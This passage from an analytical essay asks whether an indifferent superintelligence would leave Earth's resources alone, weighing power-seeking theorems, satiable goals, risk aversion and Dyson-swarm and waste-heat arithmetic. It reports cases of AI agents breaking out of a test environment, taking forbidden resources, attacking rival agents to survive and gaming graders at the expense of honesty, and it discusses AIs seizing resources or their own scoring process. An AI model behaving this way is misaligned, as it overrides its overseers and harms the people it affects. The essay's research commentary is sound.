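On those figures, all the energy stored in living things equals only about ten days of sunlight. An AI that burned every forest would get a small amount of energy once, whereas the land underneath could supply power for as long as the Sun shines. Human bodies would be worth even less to it, since all the people alive weigh less than a ten-trillionth of what Earth weighs. People would be in danger mainly because they occupy the land and use its sunlight, and less because, in a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*,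 they are made of atoms which an AI could use for something else.

Even with present technology, collecting that sunlight yields much more energy than it uses. A solar panel typically recovers the energy used to make it within a year or two and lasts about 25 years. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue more generally that if humans can so easily get more out of Earth's resources than they put in, a superintelligence could too.

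Humans have done this without a hostile species defending the land, though, and an AI might have to fight for it. In the model, human resistance is part of how the region responds to the AI's actions, and the AI can predict that response perfectly. Resistance might make Earth not worth taking for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity, but it would matter much less to one with an overwhelming advantage. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have the latter in mind when they predict that an AI would take resources by force.

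### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises the regional model and a later family of theorems. The paper examines whether they support the claim that a wide range of AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad finds the results about indifference plausible but not very interesting for that purpose, because an AI that cared nothing for humanity would obviously treat it badly. Thorstad compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning with little concern for their welfare.

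Theorem 3 could be more worrying, since it applies to AIs that do care. Thorstad distinguishes two claims about what such an AI would do. Tradeoff Likelihood is the claim that it would sometimes move resources out of the human region to do more good elsewhere, as governments do between provinces, which would hardly be alarming. Catastrophic Tradeoff Likelihood is the alarming claim that the AI is likely to find and accept a trade that drains enough resources to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares have given no good reason to believe the second claim. The solar panel in the Sahara supports Thorstad's argument, because it meets the conditions of the theorem and harms nobody.

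Thorstad calls this kind of gap premise shifting, meaning that the theorem establishes something close to the claim that matters, but not the claim itself. Thorstad's designer neutrality challenge is that the model takes the weight on the human region as given, but real designers would choose it, and Thorstad thinks that making it large would be "a simple matter". The wise fool problem is that the AI is clever enough to overpower humanity yet has preferences as crude as a weighted count of bits. Thorstad also objects to the AI's amorality, since existing language models reproduce many human moral judgements and a superintelligence might understand and act on moral reasons too.

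Designer neutrality, the wise fool problem and amorality are all reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans, but they give no reason to think that an indifferent one would leave Earth alone. If Thorstad is right, humans would be safe because AIs cared about them, and would be just as safe with those AIs living nearby. Separation is supposed to protect humans even if developers fail to make an AI care about them, and Thorstad and the modellers agree that such an AI might take Earth's resources.

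How likely developers are to fail is a separate question. They train real AI systems on examples and cannot directly set how much humans should count, as they can in the Bit Universe by typing a number. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers some evidence that training works better than critics fear. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. The test shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but an AI can recognise what people consider wrong and still give that no weight when it acts.

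Thorstad's remaining challenge, threat durability, is that a danger matters little if it is easy to fix. Designers might cap the AI's utility, make the AI risk-averse or forbid certain acts outright. Thorstad also suggests multiplying the value of each act by γ, the AI's estimate of the probability that humans would judge the act not to be a moral catastrophe.

That last idea works well in the situation the separation argument describes. In the Bit Universe with two regions and *w* = 0, burning the human bits scores 4 and sparing them scores 2. If sparing them has a γ of 1, any γ below 1/2 for burning them protects humans. For an AI that already had the rest of the Sun's light and valued energy in proportion to its amount, Earth would add only one part in 2.2 billion, so even a γ of 0.999 for taking it would easily deter the AI. But such an AI would no longer be indifferent, because human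 judgements would count in its decisions. Its developers would have to succeed in building that in, and it would have to estimate γ honestly.

### Useful things that agents do not pursue

In stating the idea of instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that resources would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would pursue them. Gallow finds it plausible that some such things would be useful but denies that it follows that many agents would pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the wealth is not worth the time and the attempt would probably fail. Likewise, it would be irrational for an AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and hoard resources on the way to the shop.

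Thorstad draws a similar distinction using the example of robbing a bank. The money would be useful, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, out of concern for other people and for the law. An indifferent AI would have no such concern. But the time and risk that deter Gallow would matter to any agent, so Gallow's example is the better guide to what an indifferent AI would do. Gallow's example is also consistent with Theorem 2, in which the AI takes from Earth only if doing so takes little effort and improves its score.

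Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Such an AI would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and favour choices that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

This doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen and Soares, because Gallow is describing a different sort of AI. Gallow draws the AI's value for each way the world could be at random, independently of the others. Two worlds that differed only in what happened on Earth would almost certainly get different values, so this AI would practically never be indifferent to Earth. It would care about Earth in some arbitrary way, which is not much more reassuring. If Earth had a million possible futures and everything else stayed the same, the chance that the AI's favourite was the one humans most wanted would be one in a million.

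Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and doesn't rely on the regional model's assumptions about how the world works. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent with randomly generated goals is almost certain to make a choice that expands its available lotteries in every direction, as gaining more money or energy might.

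Destroying Earth's biosphere would allow an AI some outcomes that require Earth's matter, but rule out all those in which people still live there. An AI that was unsure what it would eventually want could keep more options open by leaving Earth alone for a while, since it could still use the matter later. This would protect humans only until the AI decided what it wanted.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other choice lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should rule out the one it hates, because it then gets an outcome it likes for certain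 instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise the probability of that one, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

An agent's goals matter less when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless gaining it would require great sacrifices or their prospects are already very good without it. Defenders of separation could argue that an AI free to use the rest of the solar system already has very good prospects. That depends on how much more it could do with Earth as well.

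Tarsney leaves open when one agent's gain in power means another's loss. If a group of friends would go along with whatever pizza any one of them chose, they all have complete power over the order at once. Sunlight is different, because light that falls on a solar panel cannot also grow wheat. Other recent formal work covers different motives for conflict. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that fights humans to avoid being switched off. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models one that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them.

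### A universe with no contact between its halves

Alexander Turner, who led the work on another power-seeking theorem that Thorstad criticises, has imagined a universe in which an AI would leave humans alone. It has two halves, with humans in one and the AI in the other. Humans give the AI its goals at the start, and after that neither half can affect the other. Even if those goals are badly wrong, an AI that chooses actions for their effects has no reason to attack humans or seek power over them, because nothing it does can affect them.

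In the regional model, this amounts to a human region in which the AI has no actions that yield resources, so the theorems do not apply. Turner uses the example to show that the danger from an AI's pursuit of power depends on its surroundings as well as its goals. This kind of separation would protect humans even from a malicious AI.

An AI that moved to the asteroid belt could still reach Earth, since spacecraft can cross that distance in a few years. Even another star might not be far enough away to put Earth out of reach. Suppose an AI ten light-years away sent a one-tonne self-copying factory back to Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. The trip would take a century, and the factory would carry about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. Once its copies were collecting a millionth of Earth's sunlight, they would gather that much energy in a month. Launching and braking the factory would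 take more energy than that, but an AI willing to wait would probably still gain more than it used.

Because space is expanding, sufficiently distant galaxies are receding so fast that nothing sent from them now could ever reach Earth. An AI would have to travel billions of light-years and leave no copies of itself behind to be cut off from Earth in this way.

### The assumptions that matter

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is unrealistic in several ways. For example, its AI always finds the best possible plan, which no real system could do. They argue that a powerful AI that only roughly maximised its utility would still be very likely to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. The case for taking Earth's resources does not seem to require perfect planning, because the AI would only have to notice that it would gain more resources than it used.

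The model also treats regions as independent, although an AI's activities in space could affect Earth directly. For example, solar collectors built close to the Sun might block some of Earth's light. The outlook for humans is worse without this assumption, because an indifferent AI could harm them even if it wanted nothing from Earth.

The case against premise 3 relies mainly on the AI being indifferent to humans, gaining more from Earth than it uses up exploiting it, and still having a use for what it gains. Defenders of the separation argument cannot object to the assumption of indifference, because their argument is meant to cover indifferent AIs. It is also hard to see how an AI that could easily overpower humans would fail to gain more than it used up, since people already make a living from Earth with far worse technology.

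The remaining assumption, that the AI has a use for more resources, is the most open to doubt. An AI that wanted as much as possible of something would always have a use for more resources, and premise 3 would be false for that AI. An AI that could get everything it wanted from space would be like the AI with the third region of spare bits. It would gain nothing from taking Earth, but it would also have no reason of its own to spare it.

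## Whether an AI could have enough

If an AI already had all the resources it could use, it would gain nothing from taking Earth's. Premise 3 of the separation argument would hold for that AI even if it did not care about humans. Its goal would have to be satiable, meaning that the AI could fully meet it with limited resources. The amount matters too, because an AI that stopped only after using up the solar system would be no safer for humans than one that never stopped.

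### What it would mean to be content

Let *r* be the power that an AI controls and *R* the power it needs. A satiable goal might give it the utility

*u*(*r*) = *r*/*R* up to *r* = *R*, and 1 from there on.

If *R* is one gigawatt, half a gigawatt scores 0.5, one gigawatt scores 1, and a second gigawatt adds nothing. An AI that got its gigawatt in space would have no use for Earth's sunlight.

Bounded utility is a weaker condition. The score has a ceiling, but more resources may always bring the AI a little closer to it, as in

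*u*(*r*) = 1 − e^(−*r*/*R*).

With the same *R*, ten gigawatts score 0.99995 and an eleventh adds about 0.00003. An AI could still pursue such a small gain, because diminishing returns also shrink the value of whatever it would use up to get it. If taking Earth used up ten gigawatts' worth of machinery and yielded a hundred, the AI would end up with more power, which this function always scores higher. Diminishing returns help humans only if the AI also risks losing something much larger, such as its own survival, or if it gives some weight *w* to leaving them unharmed.

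Satisficing means accepting any outcome above a threshold. A satisficing AI would accept every plan for which

EU(plan) ≥ *τ*,

where EU is expected utility, the average of a plan's possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose *τ* is 0.95. A plan to run one small station, with an expected utility of 0.96, is good enough. So is a plan to seize the solar system, with 0.9999. The rule allows the AI to be modest but doesn't require it.

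An AI might also discount the future, so that its total utility is

*V* = *u*₀ + *δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …,

where *u*ₜ is the utility it gets in year *t* and *δ* is a number below 1. If it discounts by 10 percent a year (*δ* = 1/1.1), a benefit a century away counts for about one 14,000th as much as the same benefit today. Such an AI would see almost no point in a project to settle the galaxy.

### Why contentment might be rare

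In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that an AI is unlikely to be content. They compare the desire for oxygen with the desire for wealth. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land stockpiles oxygen. Most people, however, would take an easy chance to become much richer, so someone who has both desires is insatiable overall.

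The same applies to an AI with a hundred goals whose scores add up. Once it had fully met ninety-nine of them, it would spend all its remaining resources on the last one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one cannot be fully met. If each of a hundred goals independently had a 99 percent chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them were would be only 37 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be 0.6 percent.

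But goals from the same training are unlikely to be independent. If training gave an AI a general tendency to stop when it had enough, that tendency might apply to all hundred goals. And if a messy set of goals probably includes an insatiable one, it probably also includes one about what happens on Earth, though not necessarily one humans would like.

Even an AI with a simple goal could keep wanting more resources if it were never certain of success. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could keep using energy to make sure the car was red and to build defences against anyone who might paint it blue. Suppose each doubling of the energy it uses halves the chance of failure. After thirty doublings that chance is about one in a billion, and another doubling would still reduce it.

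However, an AI this averse to failure would also have reason to avoid war. If attacking humans carried even a one-in-a-million chance of losing the car, that risk would far outweigh the further half a billionth of certainty the attack could gain. Doubt therefore gives an AI a reason to take Earth's resources only if the AI can do so with almost no risk or thinks leaving humans alone is riskier.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might want to protect something until the end of time, and would then build defences against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. An AI that discounted the future by 10 percent a year would not build defences for this reason, because a loss so far away would count for practically nothing.

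In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that satisficing is unstable because a satisficer may build a maximiser, an AI that always seeks the highest score. He compares the satisficer to a very lazy person who can create hard-working genies. Suppose the AI with the 0.95 threshold can either work for 1,000 hours on a modest station that scores 0.96, or spend ten hours writing a maximiser that will reach 0.9999. It will write the maximiser if it picks the acceptable plan that is less work for itself, but build the station if it also counts the work the maximiser would do. So a threshold alone does not make an AI safe, but whether a satisficer would build a maximiser depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

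Yudkowsky also expects unlimited goals to arise more easily because they are simpler. A goal that covers everything an AI knows about needs no extra part to limit it in space, time or effort. Yudkowsky reasons that if training produces a goal with a hundred pieces, one of them will probably be broad enough that the AI can always do slightly better by using more energy. But AI systems train on tasks that end, and their scores depend on what they do before the end. A goal about the current task might therefore be as easy to learn as one about the whole universe. This is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky offers no measurements.

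### Training for persistence

Yudkowsky has more concrete evidence about persistence. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on hacking challenges in which it had to break into a program and read a secret string of text, called a flag. In one challenge, a fault in the test kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a badly secured service that controlled the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the flag.

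OpenAI had trained o1 to answer difficult questions by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached the right answer. This taught it to notice mistakes, back up and look for other routes. Yudkowsky argues that the same habits let it get around the broken test, and that developers who train AIs to solve harder and harder problems, such as curing cancer, will make them more and more tenacious. The chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn because it searches for moves that win, not because it has any passion for chess. A version that gave pawns away when a win was certain would be more complicated to build.

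A persistent AI keeps working until it reaches its goal, but it is insatiable only if it continues afterward. Stockfish is as persistent as any program, but it stops at checkmate and doesn't try to acquire more computers for the next game. o1's detour ended once it could read the one flag it was looking for. Training on hard problems is therefore better evidence that an AI would use whatever its goal required than that its goal would require every available resource. This could still be bad for humans, because an AI with a very difficult but satiable goal might need a great deal of energy and, if it were persistent, wouldn't settle for less.

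In some experiments, models were not very persistent. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), most models could estimate a block's height quite well from noisy measurements when that was their only task. When it was one step of a larger task, they didn't make full use of this ability and did much worse. But these models were from early 2025 or before, and companies have a commercial reason to train this weakness away.

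### Limits on distance, patience and risk

An AI might care only about what happened nearby, for example within a sphere with a radius of ten kilometres. Nearly all the energy it used inside the sphere would become heat, and a black surface of that size at 27 °C can radiate about 580 gigawatts. Unless the AI let the sphere get hotter, it could use only about that much power inside, which is roughly a 300,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would be indifferent to everything outside the sphere, including humans, but it might still use the outside world to supply or defend the sphere.

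Impatience in an AI would protect humans less than it might seem, because an impatient AI would leave distant galaxies alone but would want whatever it could reach soonest, starting with Earth. Suppose an AI could get one unit of resources from Earth in a year, or a hundred units from the asteroid belt in sixty years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the unit from Earth is worth 0.91 today, and the hundred units from the belt are worth 0.33 in total. The belt's greater wealth would then no longer make Earth's resources negligible to the AI.

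A more promising idea is to make AIs prefer a safe, modest share to a risky chance at everything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The paper's main example has the utility function

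*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* here stands for the AI's wealth in dollars.

Suppose this AI has a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe if it rebels and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay it as promised. Rebellion has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. A promised payment of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $394 equals a wage of about ten cents a day. By contrast, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would require more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted humans to pay. An AI with an exponent 10,000 times smaller would require $3.94 million.

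The same function would make an AI that had settled in space reluctant to attack Earth. If it stood to lose machinery worth only $1,000, it would not attack for any prize, however large, unless the chance of failure was below about one in 22,000. But Forethought acknowledges that risk aversion doesn't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. A superintelligence that had already built an industry in space might be that certain. Forethought expects the method to be most useful earlier, with AIs whose rebellions could fail. Too much risk aversion may also lead an AI to prefer a small but almost certain theft to a larger payment it is less sure of receiving.

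Developers would also have to give the AI the right attitude to risk. Forethought is cautiously optimistic because a wide range of attitudes would work and because risk-averse choices are easy to reward accurately. But affordable training has to use small gambles, while safety depends on how the AI behaves when the stakes are astronomical. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* studies this problem in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Scarcity might also change an AI's attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* models agents that have to stop when their resources run out, and shows that this threat can make them more cautious or more reckless.

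Even an AI that could be satisfied might be dangerous until it had enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would start on Earth, so its most direct way to obtain even a few solar systems might be to use up the planet. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts would be much less of a threat, but it could get them from existing data centres and would have little reason to leave Earth.

### What current AI systems do

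Current language models rarely gather resources their tasks don't require. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave each a series of ten maintenance tasks. Each model went through the series ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. The conditions varied whether the model faced a threat of termination for poor results and whether it received a warning that people would check for shortcuts. One of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged whether the models had sought power, for example by hoarding resources, gaining unnecessary privileges or hiding what they did.

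The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40. After correction, the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to 5.6 percent across models. The rate of acquiring unneeded resources averaged only 0.87 percent even before correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, and it often started on later tasks without instructions because it had imagined what they required. Azarm and colleagues consider this closer to confusion than to strategy. They checked only a sample of the tasks the judge passed as harmless, so they may have missed some cases.

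Models that worked on a task for 16 to 20 turns sought power in 8.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent for those that finished within five. This fits Yudkowsky's worry about persistence. Grok 4 Fast, which usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, had a corrected power-seeking rate of zero, but it never completed more than 43 percent of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like an AI with a threshold. It was told that it would be terminated if its pass rate ended below 70 percent, and it went back to repair earlier failures when its rate was 69 percent.

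*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would break rules to get what a task required. It gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually against policy. In one job, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and could take credits from another team. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none.

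Shortcuts rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 when the approved procedure could not succeed, but telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. In one of the budget runs, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and broke the rules by taking credits from another team, though it took only the 500 the task needed. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished.

Agents behaved worse in a simulation where running out of energy meant death. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill each other for it. In one test, two agents began side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, the two Gemini models attacked in 50 percent, and the Claude models never attacked. Adding the sentence "You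 are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's rate to 17 percent. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, so each condition may have had as few as six trials.

When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents went on exploring. Masumori and Ikegami describe the settled agents as satisficing. The difference suggests that contentment can vary between models with the same instructions.

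*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested more directly whether models could recognise "enough". In one game, a model had to keep a quantity near a target by deciding how much to consume at each of 100 steps. It earned a point for every unit it consumed, but once the quantity was more than ten units above the target, each further unit of excess added ten points to that step's penalty. The researchers ran this and three related games ten times each with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models often played sensibly for tens of steps, then drifted into patterns such as consuming far too much or pursuing one objective while neglecting another.

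Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to an AI that maximises a single quantity without limit. They also suggest some failures may come from a model copying its own earlier moves. In another game, GPT-4o mini consumed too little, which is hard to explain as greed. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model can understand a limit and still fail to stay within it.

More capable agents have caused more serious trouble. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation went outside their assigned environment, as the independent evaluator METR described in August.

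### From current models to a superintelligence

Most of these agents had a job with a definite end, so we can learn little from their behaviour about what an AI would do with resources once nobody was giving it tasks. They also had little power. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about easygoing people. A friend may show no wish to rule the universe, but they have never had the chance, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

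Further training could also change models' goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models try to satisfy their developers or the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

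They used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during its training, without its safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

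A model like this might show restraint in an experiment because it expects restraint to score well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they could not detect suspicions that a model did not express.

It is also unclear whether a reward-seeking AI could ever have enough. If the highest possible score is 1, the AI can reach it with few resources, so its goal seems possible to satisfy fully. But Højmark and colleagues warn that it might eventually try to seize the scoring process. It would then have that process to guard for as long as it cared about future scores, much like the AI with the red car.

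### The silence of the sky

The lack of visible AIs elsewhere in the universe might be evidence about what superintelligent AIs want. If such AIs had arisen on other planets and usually wanted all the resources they could get, we should have seen some by now. A probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. An AI that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would still have to release the energy as infrared heat, and a survey called G-HAT found no obvious case of this. One explanation is that AIs are usually content with much less.

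Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues instead that stable civilisations with self-extending, AI-run industry in space probably never arose close enough to reach us. If they had, Ivliev thinks, at least one would have sent out probes, if only to keep backups of its knowledge. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in half a day. Ivliev therefore expects even a civilisation with no wish for an empire to expand a little, using small machines that would be hard to see. Tomaswick's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026), in Live Science, is based on this paper.

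The silence is stronger evidence of contentment if superintelligent AIs are common. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether such AIs are generally content or insatiable. Let *q* be the chance that at least one arose where we would have seen it by now if it were insatiable. After seeing nothing, that person should put the probability of contentment at 1/(2 − *q*). If *q* is 0.9, this is 91 percent, but if *q* is 0.01, it is only 50.3 percent. As *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches* (2026) points out, the prior odds of finding alien technology are a subjective judgement, and people can reasonably choose different values.

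The lack of any sign of an insatiable AI near Earth is even weaker evidence against such AIs, because humans could not have evolved on a planet that one had already consumed. Searches of other galaxies largely avoid this problem, but they would miss an AI that stopped after using up a single solar system, including its builders' planet.

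## What it would cost an AI to keep Earth habitable

An AI that always had a use for more energy would lose time and sunlight by keeping Earth fit for humans. While most of its industry was still on Earth, it would have to hold back any growth that overheated or poisoned the planet. Once it had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to let a little sunlight reach Earth. The lost time would probably be the larger loss, though the lost sunlight is easier to calculate.

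### Earth's share of sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* its light covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, whose radius is *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*²/(4*d*²).

With *R* at 6,371 kilometres and *d* at 149.6 million kilometres, this is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky compares an AI that gives up this share to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault would never miss the money, but a stranger who asked for it would probably not get it. Yudkowsky accepts that the AI would lose very little, but denies that this alone is a reason for it to give up the share. Whether an AI would want to do so depends on its goals.

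Keeping people alive takes much less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that everyone alive needs 800 gigawatts. On Arnault's scale, that is about a thirtieth of a cent. But people need that energy as food, and crops convert only about one percent of sunlight into food energy, so growing enough would take at least 80 terawatts of sunlight. That is still less than a two-thousandth of what reaches Earth.

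### Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm

A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. An AI could build one without touching Earth. According to one answer in the LessWrong discussion *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?*, the planet Mercury spread evenly over a sphere the size of its orbit would form a layer 1.4 millimetres thick. A mirror can be much thinner than that. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), estimated that taking Mercury apart to build a swarm would take about 31 years.

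A complete swarm at that distance would block Earth's sunlight unless the AI left a gap. If the Sun were a single point, the gap at any moment would need to cover only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sphere. But the gap would have to follow Earth, so over a year it would trace a ring around the swarm. The ring covers *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000. An AI that kept the whole ring empty would give up nearly 100,000 times as much light as Earth receives.

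The real ring would have to be wider still, because the Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across. A person on Earth sees the whole Sun through a patch of Mercury's orbital sphere about 850,000 kilometres wide. A ring of that width takes up 0.7 percent of the sphere.

Keeping the ring empty would also be awkward. Every ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice, so every collector would pass through the ring. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes reflectors that the pressure of sunlight holds in orbits stacked in parallel planes. The paper suggests this arrangement to reduce collisions, but it could also keep the ring clear.

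Steering the collectors would save most of the lost light. Each one could turn edge-on while it passed between Earth and the Sun, then turn back. At any moment, the edge-on collectors would leave about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere open. Nearly all the light passing through would miss Earth, and the AI could catch most of that with a second set of collectors farther out. With enough of these, its loss would fall towards the original $77.

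| How the AI lets sunlight reach Earth | Share of the Sun's light lost | Loss out of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Catches all light except what hits Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Turns collectors edge-on as they pass | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Leaves a ring empty, if the Sun were a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| Leaves a ring empty at Mercury's distance, for the real Sun | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

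The AI could also close the gap and light Earth artificially, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposes. If it used three watts of sunlight for every watt it beamed to Earth, it would lose 1.4 parts in a billion of the Sun's output, or about $230.

An ordinary swarm would let far more sunlight escape than Earth receives. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers collectors in random orbits, which often shade one another. They catch a fraction 1 − e^(−*τ*) of the light, where *τ* is their total area divided by the area of the sphere. If their total area is three times that of the sphere, five percent of the light escapes, which is about a hundred million times Earth's share. The AI would need collectors with more than 21 times the area of the sphere to reduce the leak to the amount that Earth receives. But a random five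 percent leak would not keep Earth habitable, because Earth would get only five percent of its usual sunlight, so the AI would have to aim a gap at Earth.

The AI would also have to deal with the swarm's heat. Nearly all the energy the collectors capture ends up as infrared radiation, so a swarm at Mercury's distance would send Earth about as much heat as the Sun now does. If sunlight still came through a gap, Earth would receive roughly twice its present energy. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy it radiates, so Earth's absolute temperature would rise by 19 percent, or more than 50 °C.

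A swarm beyond Earth's orbit needs no gap to let sunlight through, but its heat would still warm Earth. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated that a partial sphere of solar cells at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could generate four percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. A large complete sphere would warm it by 140 °C, according to Thompson in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. The supply of silicon is one reason Peters's sphere is only partial, but an AI that stopped at four percent for Earth's sake would leave the other 96 percent of the Sun's power unused.

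An AI could probably keep Earth habitable and still keep nearly all of its energy, because it could control where its waste heat went. Radiators that stay edge-on to Earth send very little heat towards it, and a film that reflects infrared but lets visible light through could protect the planet from the rest. Either would require extra hardware.

### Heat from industry on Earth

Earth could become unlivable long before a Dyson swarm was finished. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes this point in a reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that a swarm would block Earth's sunlight, and he thinks the by-products matter much more.

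Heat is the by-product that no technology can avoid. Machines turn almost all the energy they use into heat, and Earth can shed extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. Let *S* be the sunlight that Earth absorbs and *Q* the heat that machines add. Starting from today's average of 288 K (15 °C), the surface would settle at roughly

*T* = 288 K × (1 + *Q*/*S*)^(1/4).

Earth receives 174,000 terawatts of sunlight and reflects about 30 percent, so it absorbs about 122,000 terawatts (*S*). Humanity used about 20 terawatts in 2022 (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). The waste heat from this use warms Earth by only about a hundredth of a degree, and today's global warming comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases.

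Six doublings would raise power use from 20 terawatts to 1,280, about one percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and warm the planet by about 0.7 °C, which would be unpleasant but survivable. The warming would reach nearly 6 °C after nine doublings, 11 °C after ten and about 40 °C after twelve. Balbi and Lingam treat 6, 12 and 42 °C as danger thresholds and think the simple formula underestimates the warming. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

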